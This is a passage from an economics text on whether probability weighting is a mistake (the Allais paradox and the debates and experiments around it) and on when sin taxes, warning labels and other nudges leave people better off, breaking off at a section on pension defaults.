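A course in probability can correct people's beliefs about the odds, but people who weight probabilities may already know them. Teaching these people to give a 1 percent chance a weight of 1 percent makes them better off only if their original weighting was a mistake. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether such weighting is a mistake since the 1950s, mostly over two choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

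### The Allais choices

Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. You choose one gamble from each of two pairs. The amounts come from *Uncertainty*, a survey of decision theory.

| Ticket drawn | Long-shot pair: safer | Long-shot pair: riskier | Sure-thing pair: safer | Sure-thing pair: riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 7–13 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $0 |
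| 14–100 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

In the long-shot pair, most people prefer the 6 percent chance of $75,000 to the 13 percent chance of $25,000. In the sure-thing pair, most take the certain $25,000. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 156 money managers similar choices, using the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index instead of tickets. In the long-shot pair 77 percent took the riskier gamble, and in the sure-thing pair 68 percent took the safer one, so at least 45 percent did both.

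Nobody who maximises expected utility can give both. Taking the riskier gamble in the long-shot pair means that

0.06U($75,000) + 0.07U($0) + 0.87U($0) > 0.13U($25,000) + 0.87U($0)

and taking the safer gamble in the sure-thing pair means that

0.13U($25,000) + 0.87U($25,000) > 0.06U($75,000) + 0.07U($0) + 0.87U($25,000)

If we cancel the 0.87 terms, 0.06U($75,000) + 0.07U($0) has to be both more and less than 0.13U($25,000). A utility function can fit a cautious person who takes the safer gamble both times or a bold person who takes the riskier one both times, but no utility function can fit someone who switches.

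The common answers break the independence axiom. If you prefer gamble A to gamble B, independence requires you also to prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. Here A is $25,000 for certain, B is a 6-in-13 chance of $75,000, and p is 0.13. C is nothing in the long-shot pair and $25,000 in the sure-thing pair. The case for the axiom is that tickets 14 and above pay the same whichever option you choose, so you should consider only tickets 1 to 13, and for those tickets the two pairs are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory rests on a version of this principle, gave the common answers when he first met the problem. He then set it out in a table of tickets, decided that his long-shot answer was an error, and changed it.

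Probability weighting explains the switch. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of the dollars she wins, and she weights probabilities using the curve with α = 0.5. In the long-shot pair, giving up tickets 7 to 13 cuts her chance of a prize from 13 percent to 6 percent, which feels to her like a drop of 5.3 points, from 24.0 to 18.7. In the sure-thing pair, giving up the same tickets cuts her chance from 100 percent to 93 percent, which feels like a drop of 23.6 points, from 100 to 76.4. In the long-shot pair, she therefore values the riskier gamble at about $2,600 in cash and the safer one at about $1,400, so she takes the riskier one. In the sure-thing pair, she values the riskier gamble at about $20,300, so she takes the $25,000. Without the weighting, she would take the safer gamble both times.

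People can give the Allais answers without being drawn to lottery tickets. Suppose a man's utility equals the dollars he wins, and he gives a probability p the weight p^1.3, so every chance of doing better counts for less than its actual probability. He values the riskier long-shot gamble at about $1,930 and the other at about $1,760, so he takes the riskier one. In the sure-thing pair, he values the riskier gamble at about $24,000, so he takes the certain $25,000. Yet he would pay only 25 cents for a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $100. A defence of his caution would therefore not automatically justify paying $5 for the same ticket.

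### Can a trader exploit people who break independence?

Some argue that breaking independence is irrational because a trader could take money from anyone who does it. Suppose the woman with the square-root utility holds the safer gamble in the long-shot pair. A trader offers to swap it for the riskier one if she pays $100. She values the riskier gamble about $1,200 more, so she agrees. The trader then draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is 13 or below.

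If the number is above 13, both gambles pay nothing and she has lost $100. If it is 13 or below, she holds a 6-in-13 chance of $75,000, which she now values at about $12,900. The trader offers her $25,000 for it, minus another $100, and she agrees again. She ends up with what her original gamble would have paid, minus $200. Whatever the number, she would have done better to refuse both trades.

A woman who foresees the second trade can refuse the first, just as people who foresee their present bias can guard against it. But she would still like to hold the riskier gamble, and refuses it only because she knows she will swap it back once she hears the news. She would therefore pay up to about $1,200 for the trader to keep quiet until the end. Someone who maximises expected utility never pays to avoid such information, since at worst she can ignore it.

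The economist Mark Machina attacked a different step of the argument in 1989. The argument assumes that when the woman hears that the number is 13 or below, she values her gamble afresh, as if she had never run an 87 percent risk of getting nothing. But independence requires people to ignore outcomes that didn't happen, so the argument is circular. If she rejects independence, the risk she has already run can still matter to her. She goes on preferring the riskier gamble and turns down the second trade.

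Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She tells him he has had his chance, and few people would call her irrational.

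The philosopher Edward McClennen offered another way out, which he called resolute choice. The woman may well want the $25,000 when the trader offers it, but she keeps to her original plan because people who keep to such plans do better than people who don't. Critics reply that she needs a reason to keep to the plan once she no longer wants to. Machina's version raises the awkward question of how far back to look. If past risks still count, her choice today might depend on a bet she could have lost ten years ago.

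The argument gives a planner weak evidence of harm, because the trader has to know the woman's preferences, control what she learns and when, and find her unprepared. She could also protect herself by sticking to her plans, without changing how she weighs probabilities.

### Caring about the spread of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who break independence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Suppose a gamble gives a better outcome x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise. In her theory its value is

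u(y) + r(p)[u(x) − u(y)]

This is the rank-dependent formula with r in place of T, written to bring out a different meaning. The person starts from the utility of the worst outcome, u(y), and adds the possible improvement, scaled by how much she values a chance of getting it. If r(p) = p², an even chance of improvement adds a quarter of the improvement's value. She correctly believes that heads will come up half the time, but she cares more about her guaranteed minimum than about what she might gain.

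An example of the kind Buchak uses is a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads wins a rare stamp and tails wins a pair of gloves. In the other, heads wins both and tails wins nothing. If owning the stamp makes the gloves neither more nor less desirable, expected utility gives the tosses the same value, half the value of the stamp plus half the value of the gloves. Many people would prefer the toss that is sure to win them something, and it is hard to say what they have misunderstood. Buchak argues that rational people choose suitable means to their ends, but that their ends alone don't settle whether to secure a decent minimum or go for the best result.

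Defenders of expected utility can reply that the Allais answers do not violate independence. A person who gambles in the sure-thing pair and wins nothing has given up a certain $25,000 and will probably regret it. "Nothing, with regret" is a worse outcome than "nothing", so the 0.07U($0) terms in the two pairs differ and the contradiction disappears. This may be right for people who expect to feel regret. But others want the guarantee for its own sake, and if theorists can relabel the outcomes whenever a choice seems to violate expected utility, no choice could count against it.

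A harder objection concerns repeated gambles. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argued in 2019 that if people judge their choices over a lifetime as a whole, Buchak's theory gives them almost the same advice as expected utility, because good and bad luck largely average out. For example, the lottery player with α = 0.5 values a 1 percent chance of $100 at $11.70 and buys a ticket every week for $5. If she judges the tickets one at a time, a year's 52 tickets are worth $608 to her and cost $260. Taken as a single gamble, they give her about a 41 percent chance of winning at least once and a 10 percent chance of winning at least twice. With the same weighting curve, she values that gamble at about $99, so she would refuse to pay $260 for it.

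Her weekly and yearly judgements conflict, much as Norma's judgements about pizza did before and during lunch. The conflict doesn't prove that the yearly judgement is right, but a planner could show her the yearly odds and costs without asking her to weigh probabilities differently. The objection has less force, and Buchak's defence is strongest, when the stakes are large and the choice comes once, as with the Allais gambles or a house fire.

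### Do people stand by their choices?

A planner also needs to know what ordinary people think of their choices on reflection. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students the Allais problem and then a written argument against whatever each student had chosen. Students who had violated independence read a Savage-style case for the axiom, and the rest read an Allais-style case against it. Few changed their answers, and violations remained common. In a second study, students read both arguments before choosing, and they tended to find Allais's more convincing.

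Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Their volunteers first decided whether they wanted their choices to follow certain general rules, including the independence axiom. Money was at stake, because the researchers might use a chosen rule to pick a lottery for a volunteer. The list also included rules that contradicted the axioms, to catch people who would agree to anything. The volunteers then chose between lotteries, some of them modelled on the Allais problem. When volunteers broke a rule they had adopted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Most people adopted the axioms and few adopted the contradictory rules. Those who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices.

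The way each study presented the axiom may explain much of the difference. Slovic and Tversky's students could read a good argument for breaking it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's volunteers saw it first as a sensible-sounding rule and later as a commitment they had failed to keep. A rule can look better in the abstract than when following it means giving up a certain $25,000 for a gamble. Some people may also have revised their choices to avoid looking inconsistent.

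The revisions are good evidence that some people would choose differently in another frame, but they don't establish a misunderstanding, which Bernheim and Taubinsky's definition of a mistake also requires. They do suggest that a teacher could explain independence and let people decide whether to follow it, though only some will.

### The same pattern without risk

Another way to look for misunderstanding is to remove the risk and see whether the odd valuations remain. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) did this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box opened at random, giving a 90 percent chance of $25. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk can't justify valuing the mirror at anything but $22.50.

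Volunteers valued each set by choosing between it and a rising series of sure amounts. For lotteries, they showed what economists call the fourfold pattern. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and they overestimated the cost of unlikely losses and underestimated the cost of likely ones. Probability weighting predicts this pattern. But in the main version of the experiment, with 184 people recruited online, the pattern was about 97 percent as strong for the mirrors, which involved no probabilities. People who showed it more strongly in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. By Oprea's classification, 82 percent showed the pattern without risk, and 14 percent showed it only when there was risk.

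Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from shortcuts people take when something is hard to value. On this view, the pattern is weak evidence of their taste for risk and should not count in judging their welfare. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little. When the subjects were students and the stakes were five times as high, the pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

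Critics responded that many volunteers had not understood the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75 percent of the volunteers had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent largely valued mirrors correctly and still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. Simonsohn adds on his blog, Data Colada, that 21 percent of Oprea's volunteers, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance.

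Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose four in five people value a mirror correctly and the rest answer at random between $0 and $25, for an average of $12.50. A mirror worth $2.50 would then be valued at $4.50 on average, and one worth $22.50 at $20.50. Small amounts look overvalued and large ones undervalued, even though most people made no error. Careless people would produce the same pattern in lotteries, which could explain the correlation between the patterns in mirrors and lotteries.

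In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea points out that the critics had also switched from averages to medians. Among volunteers with no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the usual direction, and their correlation with lottery valuations remained about as strong. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Volunteers had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went. *"Complexity" 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) defends the use of medians.

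Oprea's point about teaching is good, since a wrong first answer doesn't prove lasting confusion. But a minority of careless answers can distort averages, so averages can't show that most people who understood the mirrors misvalued them. Simple choices between two options avoid much of this problem, because random answers push the result towards an even split. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such an experiment and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, though Ferdinand Vieider had earlier found almost no difference in a similar test. The evidence supports Oprea's claim that some apparent probability weighting is careless valuation, but leaves open how much.

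Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes many readers' conclusion that Oprea's result refuted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which includes probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky presented their theory as a description of what people do, and wrote in 1979 that such behaviour led to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also expected similar distortions where there was no risk. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, agrees that he had not rejected the theory as a description. He and Wakker both think a planner should leave probability weighting out of welfare judgements.

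Wakker and two colleagues had proposed a way to do so in 2001. Suppose a woman values an even chance of $100 at $43. A planner who assumes expected utility would infer that each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer. But if other choices show that she gives an even chance a weight of 43 percent, her utility is proportional to dollars. Under the proposal, the planner should then combine this utility with the true probability and value the gamble at $50 on her behalf. This is an example of what Infante and colleagues call preference purification, and it is right only if the weighting is an error. That is harder to assume of the critics' best-informed volunteers, who valued a sure average correctly but still weighted the probabilities of lotteries. They evidently understood how the gambles paid, though they might not defend their valuations on reflection.

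### One insurance policy, several verdicts

Economists can avoid deciding whether probability weighting is a mistake by judging people's choices against their own attitudes to risk. Harrison and Ross describe how this works for insurance in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*. Researchers ask a person to choose between many pairs of simple lotteries and test whether expected utility or rank-dependent utility better describes the choices. They then use the better-fitting formula to estimate what an insurance policy is worth to that person. By the person's own standard, it is a mistake to pay more than this or to turn down a policy that costs less.

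Harrison and J. M. Ng applied the method in a laboratory experiment in which people knew the exact chance of a loss. They found that 60 percent of the insurance purchases left the buyer worse off. A planner can therefore identify mistaken purchases without calling anyone's attitude to risk a mistake, provided people have the same attitude to risk when they buy insurance as when they choose between lotteries. Harrison and Ross argue that economists need some assumption of this kind to call any purchase a mistake.

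They used the same approach to test a lesson about investment funds on 193 employees of the University of Cape Town. The researchers compared the portfolio each person chose with the best one for that person's estimated attitude to risk. People who received the lesson lost about 57 rand (roughly $5) less on average from choosing badly. Those who weighted probabilities benefited more than those who didn't. Their gains were measured by their own attitudes to risk, so a lesson can help such people even if probability weighting is a legitimate taste.

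The choice of standard matters a great deal for a single purchase. Suppose a woman has $10,000 and a 5 percent chance of losing $6,400 of it, which is an expected loss of $320. She pays $600 for full insurance. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she weights probabilities with α = 0.5.

| Standard | Most the cover is worth to her | Verdict on paying $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Her purchase itself | At least $600 | Better off |
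| Her own utility and probability weighting | $1,556 | $956 better off |
| Her own utility with true probabilities | $396 | $204 worse off |
| Expected utility fitted afresh to her choices | $411 | $189 worse off |
| Average money | $320 | $280 worse off |

By her own standard, $1,160 of the cover's value comes from probability weighting and only $76 from the curvature of her utility. This fits the view in *Uncertainty* that people buy insurance mainly because they overweight small probabilities. If the cover cost $350, it would be worth buying by her own standard and by both expected-utility standards. At any price from about $411 to $1,556, whether it is worth buying depends on the standard.

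The $411 comes from a calculation that Harrison and Ross suggest for readers who don't accept rank-dependent utility as a guide to welfare. The planner ignores how she weights probabilities and finds the expected-utility formula that best fits her choices between lotteries. In this example, the planner knows only that she values an even chance of $100 at about $19. Expected utility can explain such a low value only if her utility function curves more sharply, which raises the value of the cover a little above $396.

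Even a planner who accepts people's own attitudes has to decide which formula describes them. Rank-dependent utility always fits a person's choices at least as well as expected utility, because it includes expected utility as a special case. Harrison and Ross therefore treat people as expected-utility maximisers unless a statistical test rejects this. The share of Cape Town employees who counted as expected-utility maximisers was 50 percent with a 10 percent threshold for rejection, 57 percent with a 5 percent threshold, and 67 percent with a 1 percent threshold. Subject 22, whose test gave p = 0.099, counted as weighting probabilities at the 10 percent threshold but as an expected-utility maximiser at the 5 percent threshold.

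If the insurance buyer had the same test result, a planner using the 10 percent threshold would conclude that her policy left her $956 better off, while one using the 5 percent threshold would treat her as an expected-utility maximiser and conclude that it left her $189 worse off. Here the stricter threshold makes the planner quicker to call her purchase a mistake, even though it sounds more cautious.

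## When does a tax or a nudge leave people better off?

A corrective tax adds the same amount to everyone's price, but people differ in how much harm they overlook. A $5 tax on a pack of cigarettes helps Anna, who overlooks the damage to her health, but harms Ben, who already takes it into account. A planner who can set only one tax has to weigh her gain against his loss. We assume for now that the planner has decided what counts as a mistake and can measure it.

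### The best single tax

Suppose person i overvalues each unit of a good by bᵢ dollars, which is the person's bias. The good costs c dollars a unit to make, shops sell it at cost, and the planner adds a tax of t dollars a unit. The person keeps buying until the next unit seems worth only its price, c + t, when it is really worth c + t − bᵢ. The person would be best off stopping when the next unit is really worth c, so the remaining error is bᵢ − t.

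Let D be the number of extra units a person buys for each dollar of error. Someone with an error of bᵢ − t buys D(bᵢ − t) units too many. The first of these is worth almost as much as it costs, and the last is worth bᵢ − t dollars less than it costs, so on average each one loses half that amount. The person's total loss is

½D(bᵢ − t)²

If the tax is larger than the bias, the person buys too few units, and the formula gives the loss from that instead. If D is the same for everybody, the average loss per person is

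½D[(b̄ − t)² + Var(b)]

where b̄ is the mean bias and Var(b) is its variance, the average squared distance of people's biases from the mean. The tax appears only in the first term, which falls to zero when t = b̄. The best tax therefore equals the average bias, and the loss from the variance remains. If some people respond to prices more than others, their biases should count for more in the average. If the good also harms other people, the planner adds that harm to the tax.

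Tax payments don't count as a loss in this formula, because the government can hand the money back. Suppose D = 1 and two people have the same tastes. One has no bias and buys four units at the untaxed price. The other has a bias of $2 and buys six. A tax of $1, the average bias, cuts their purchases to three and five. The government collects $8 and gives each of them $4.

- The unbiased person now buys one unit too few, which costs him 50 cents. He pays $3 in tax and gets $4 back, so he ends up 50 cents better off.
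- The biased person still buys one unit too many, but her loss from buying too much falls from $2 to 50 cents. She pays $5 in tax and gets $4 back, so she also ends up 50 cents better off.

The standard theory of such taxes comes from *Optimal sin taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006), which dropped the usual assumption that all consumers have perfect self-control. It showed that a tax on unhealthy goods can make everyone better off if the government returns the proceeds, because people with good self-control tend to buy less and so get back more than they pay. But someone with good self-control who likes the good a lot can end up worse off. If the unbiased person bought eight units before the tax instead of four, he would end up $1.50 worse off.

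In a related article, *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use the example of potato chips, which give pleasure now and damage health later. Someone with β = 0.8 counts only 80 percent of the later damage when deciding whether to open a bag. If a bag does $1 of damage, that person ignores 20 cents of it, so the right tax is much smaller than the damage.

### Taxes on sugary drinks

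*Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019) applies this reasoning to sugary drinks. By mid-2019, seven American cities and 39 countries taxed them, and the most common rate in the cities was 1 cent per ounce.

Part of the tax is for harm to others. When sugary drinks make people ill, insurers and the government pay most of the medical bills, about 0.8 or 0.9 cents per ounce consumed. The rest is for internalities. To estimate these, the three economists surveyed American households about nutrition and self-control, and worked out how much less people would drink if they knew as much as dietitians and had no trouble limiting themselves. Their companion paper, *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), puts the best nationwide tax at between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce.

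Poorer people pay more of a tax on sugary drinks because they tend to drink more of them. Americans with household incomes below $25,000 drink about 200 calories' worth a day, compared with 117 for those with incomes above $75,000. But people who drink more may also gain more from cutting down. Whether the tax hurts them depends on how much they cut down and how much harm they were ignoring.

A rough calculation shows how these effects compare. Two hundred calories a day is about 17 ounces. If shops pass on all of a 1-cent-per-ounce tax, the drinks cost 3.6 cents an ounce, and a 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by 1.4 percent, as the economists estimate, a person in the poorer group would drink between 6 and 7 ounces less a day and pay about $38 a year in tax on the rest. If they had been ignoring 1 cent of harm per ounce, drinking less would be worth about $12 a year to them after subtracting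 the lost enjoyment. If they had been ignoring 2 cents, it would be worth about $36, almost as much as the tax. In either case, they may also benefit from how the government uses the revenue.

A planner who gives extra weight to the poor has a reason to raise a tax on sugary drinks, because poor people get a disproportionate share of the health gains, and a reason to lower it, because they also pay a disproportionate share of the tax. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky find that poorer people buy more sugary drinks mainly because their tastes differ, not because they have less money. A more generous income tax therefore can't fully make up for what they pay, which favours a lower tax on the drinks.

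"Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?" recommends taxing grams of sugar instead of ounces of liquid, since the sugar does the damage. A tax per ounce gives people no reason to switch to a less sugary drink. But even a tax on sugar charges careful and careless drinkers the same rate.

### Two labels with the same average effect

A nudge can affect some people more than others, which can help or hurt. A uniform price rise does this only to the extent that people respond differently to prices. Take the two people with biases of $0 and $2, and suppose a warning label lowers one person's valuation by $1 and does not change the other's. The table shows each person's remaining error and the average squared error, which is proportional to the welfare loss.

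| Policy | Error of the unbiased person | Error of the biased person | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tax of $1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label that affects the unbiased person | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Label that affects the biased person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Label that affects the unbiased person, with a tax of 50 cents | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Label that affects the biased person, with a tax of 50 cents | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

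Each label reduces total purchases by one unit, so they would look equally successful in a study that measured only purchases. But one raises the loss by a quarter, while the other cuts it by three-quarters, more than the best tax can alone.

A warning label could plausibly leave people worse off. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which some people pay no attention to their health and others worry about it a great deal. The inattentive people drink too much and ignore the labels. The worriers were already drinking the right amount, and the labels frighten them into drinking less.

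In general, if a label changes person i's valuation by τᵢ dollars, the variance of people's errors changes by

2Cov(b, τ) + Var(τ)

The first term is negative if the label lowers valuations most among the people who overvalue the good most. The second term is positive whenever the label affects people differently. A label whose effects are unrelated to people's biases therefore increases the variance, even if it reduces the average bias.

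The variance in bias matters most when the planner can also set a tax, because the tax can correct the average bias. Suppose everyone has a bias of $2, so a tax of $2 corrects everyone's choices. If a label then removes the bias for half the people and does nothing for the rest, the biases are $0 and $2, and no single tax can correct everyone's choices. Without a tax, the same label would have halved the loss from the bias.

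The average also matters less when producers can't easily change how much they sell. If a label puts off some buyers, the price falls and other people buy more. If producers can't change how much they sell at all, total purchases stay the same, and the label can help only if the goods end up with people who value them more.

### Labels on cars and drinks

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues ran two online experiments to measure how labels affect different people. In the first, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing a replacement for their main car, either a Ford that did 23 miles per gallon or one of three similar cars that did 30. They first stated how much they would pay for each car if fuel were free. The researchers subtracted each person's likely fuel costs, based on the mileage and fuel prices the person had reported, to get the car's true value to that person. Participants then chose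 between the cars at various prices, with fuel no longer free. A person's bias was the extra amount they would pay for the Ford in these choices minus the extra amount it was truly worth to them. Participants earned more if their choices matched their stated values.

Everyone then chose again. A comparison group saw no label, while the others saw one of four: the official miles-per-gallon rating, the official estimate of average fuel costs, an estimate based on their own driving, or a badge for cleaner cars. People's answers vary between rounds even without a label, so the researchers used the comparison group to measure this ordinary variation. Any extra variation among people who saw labels showed how much the labels' effects differed from person to person.

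For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 2,619 participants through Facebook. They took a nutrition quiz and said how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Three days later, they chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks at various prices. They then chose again with a nutrition panel, a stop-sign warning, a graphic warning or no label. About one in five received a pack they had chosen, with the price taken from their payment.

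In the table below, bias means overvaluing the less fuel-efficient car or the sugary drink compared with the alternative. The welfare effects include harm to others.

| | Cars, per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | $135 | $2.56 |
| Average harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average effect of labels on valuation | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of that effect | $174 | $0.86 |
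| Welfare effect of labels without a tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| The same, if labels affected everyone equally | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
| Welfare effect of labels alongside the best tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

The labels pushed people in the right direction on average, but their effects varied so widely that the car labels did no good overall. The drink labels did some good without a tax but a little harm when combined with the optimal tax. All the welfare effects are small compared with the products' prices, which are about $5,600 a year to lease a car and about $4 for a 12-pack of drinks.

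The car result is too imprecise to show whether the labels help or harm. The estimated covariance between bias and the labels' effects is −7,744, with a standard error of 21,348. Changing the covariance by one standard error would move the welfare estimate by about $13 a year, far more than any welfare effect in the table. But the experiment does show that a $59 average effect is not enough to establish a benefit.

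The drink estimates are more precise, but they depend more on what the planner counts as a mistake. The average participant got 70 percent of the nutrition questions right, compared with 92 percent for dietitians and nutritionists in earlier research. By the researchers' formula, this gap accounts for about 71 cents of the $2.56 bias. The other $1.85 comes from people saying they drink more than they should. A planner who counts only misinformation as a mistake would include only the 71 cents.

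Such a planner would also judge the labels more favorably. They seemed to work best on people who knew less about nutrition, though the difference was not statistically significant. They worked significantly less well on people with poor self-control. The effect of the graphic warning was just over a third as large among people who said they "definitely" drank too much as among everyone else. The labels may therefore be fairly well targeted, unless lapses of self-control count as mistakes, in which case they mostly miss the people who make them.

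On average, people also said they would pay about $2 to have the nutrition panel on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. The welfare effects in the table leave out these hypothetical answers. Including them would make the nutrition panel look much better and the graphic warning much worse, even though the graphic warning appeared to reduce demand more.

The online choices were simpler than real shopping, and Allcott, Cohen and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. But they expect labels in shops to have varied effects too, because shops contain more distractions.

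### What recipients would pay for a nudge

One way to account for people's feelings about a nudge is to ask what they would pay to receive it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this for home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They asked recipients to choose between further reports and various sums of money, and allowed for some people being willing to pay to stop the letters.

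Evaluations of home energy reports usually count the value of the energy saved and subtract the cost of the programme. They usually leave out the discomfort of a colder room, the effort of sealing windows, and the guilt people may feel when a letter arrives. Suppose a report leads a family to save $10 on heating, and it would take $7 to make up for the discomfort and effort. The family is $3 better off, but the usual evaluation counts a benefit of $10. The amount the family would pay for the report should reflect both the savings and the discomfort and effort.

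By this measure, the reports still do more good than harm. But the usual method overstates their benefits by a factor of 3.7, according to the working-paper version of the study. Allcott and Kessler estimate that the overstatement for home energy reports might total $620 million. They also find that sending the reports only to suitable households would double the gains.

The method treats what people would pay for a nudge as a good measure of its value to them, even though the reason for nudging them is that their willingness to pay may be mistaken. Someone who underestimates the cost of heating may also underestimate how much a report would save them. The method works best for people who have already received several reports, because they have some idea of what the reports are like and how they respond to them.

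### Nudges and taxes in five markets

In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) compare nudges with taxes and subsidies on a much larger scale. They gathered 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of electricity, cigarettes, flu vaccines, household water and alcohol. For each market, they divide the average effect of nudges by the average effect of a 1 percent price change to find the price change that would have the same effect as a nudge. For example, nudges cut household electricity use by 4.75 percent on average, and a 1 percent price rise cuts it by 0.45 percent, so the average nudge has the same effect as a tax of about 11 percent.

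The table gives yearly gains per household for electricity and water, and per smoker, drinker or potential vaccine recipient in the other markets. These gains are measured from a starting point with no taxes or subsidies. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how much of the best tax or subsidy corrects internalities rather than effects on other people.

| Market | Price change equivalent to the average nudge | Benefit per public dollar spent on nudges | Yearly gain from the nudge | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy | Share of that tax or subsidy due to internalities |
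|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11% tax | $2.03 | $104 | $744 | 7% |
| Cigarettes | 28% tax | $19.95 | $104 | $69 | 77% |
| Flu vaccines | 104% subsidy | $62.14 | $28 | $61 | 22% |
| Water | 17% tax | $2.33 | $23 | $26 | 48% |
| Alcohol | 34% tax | $4.38 | $196 | $278 | 41% |

Nudges provide good value per public dollar because they are cheap. A flu-vaccine nudge, for example, costs about 55 cents per person. But sending the same person many more reminders would not keep increasing the benefit, while a government can keep raising a tax or subsidy until it reaches the best level. The average electricity nudge has the same effect as a tax of 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the best tax is about 20 cents. Taxes and subsidies therefore produce larger total gains in every market except cigarettes.

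The electricity result is weak evidence about internalities, however, because 19 cents of the 20-cent tax is for harm to others, mostly from carbon emissions. A letter about the neighbours' energy use was unlikely to make households act as though they bore all the harm from climate change themselves. Cigarettes are the only one of the five markets in which most of the tax is for harm people do to themselves, and the only one in which the nudge produces the larger total gain.

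This pattern arises partly because List and colleagues' main assumption is that a nudge completely removes each person's bias and has no unpleasant side effects. Such a nudge leaves only the harm to others uncorrected, while the best tax leaves only the variance of people's biases. The nudge therefore does better when the standard deviation of the biases is larger than the harm to others in dollars per unit. If a good harms nobody but its buyer, the nudge is always at least as good as a tax, so the assumption favours the nudge in the markets where internalities matter most.

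To test the assumption, List and colleagues recalculate the gains for nudges that remove only part of the bias. In the label experiments, car labels offset about 44 percent of the average bias ($59 out of $135), and drink labels offset about 17 percent (43 cents out of $2.56). They also use the car figure for electricity and water, and the drink figure for cigarettes, vaccines and alcohol. Taxes and subsidies still produce larger gains than nudges in the same four markets, and now in the cigarette market too.

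The test's result also depends heavily on the share of bias that a nudge removes, which nobody has measured in these markets. If a nudge removes all of a smoker's bias, the observed response implies that smokers overlook about $2.25 of harm per pack. If it removes only 17 percent, the same response implies about $13 per pack, which is more than the pack costs. The test also assumes that a nudge removes the same share of everybody's bias, but the experiments on labels found effects that bore little relation to bias or were smaller for more biased people. List and colleagues acknowledge that this variation would make nudges less valuable than their estimates suggest.

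Whether a nudge helps also depends on existing taxes. American smokers already pay an average of $3.01 a pack in federal and state taxes, almost exactly the study's best tax of $3.00. If $3.00 is the right figure, adding a nudge would make smokers cut down too much and leave society worse off by about $6 per smoker per year. But if smokers overlook $13 of harm per pack, the current tax is far too low and a nudge could still help.

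In their averages, List and colleagues count educational leaflets as nudges, along with reminders, defaults and comparisons with neighbours, because they see no clear line between informing people and educating them. Smaller studies tend to report larger effects for electricity, cigarettes and vaccines, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. Correcting for this changes most of the estimates only a little, but it substantially reduces the estimated value of cigarette nudges per public dollar. The vaccine subsidy figures are based on only nine estimates of how people respond to prices.

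The study gives good evidence that nudges are often worth their small cost, and that they rarely do as much good as a well-set tax when a product harms other people. It gives much weaker evidence on whether nudges or taxes work better for internalities alone. In four of the five markets, using a nudge instead of a tax or subsidy would give up part of the possible gain. This matters if nudges displace stronger policies, as some critics claim.

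### Pension defaults over the long run

Most studies of nudges measure what people do soon afterwards, but a pension default is supposed to affect their savings decades later. Early studies found that far more new employees joined a pension plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. The long-run effect on saving appears to be much smaller.

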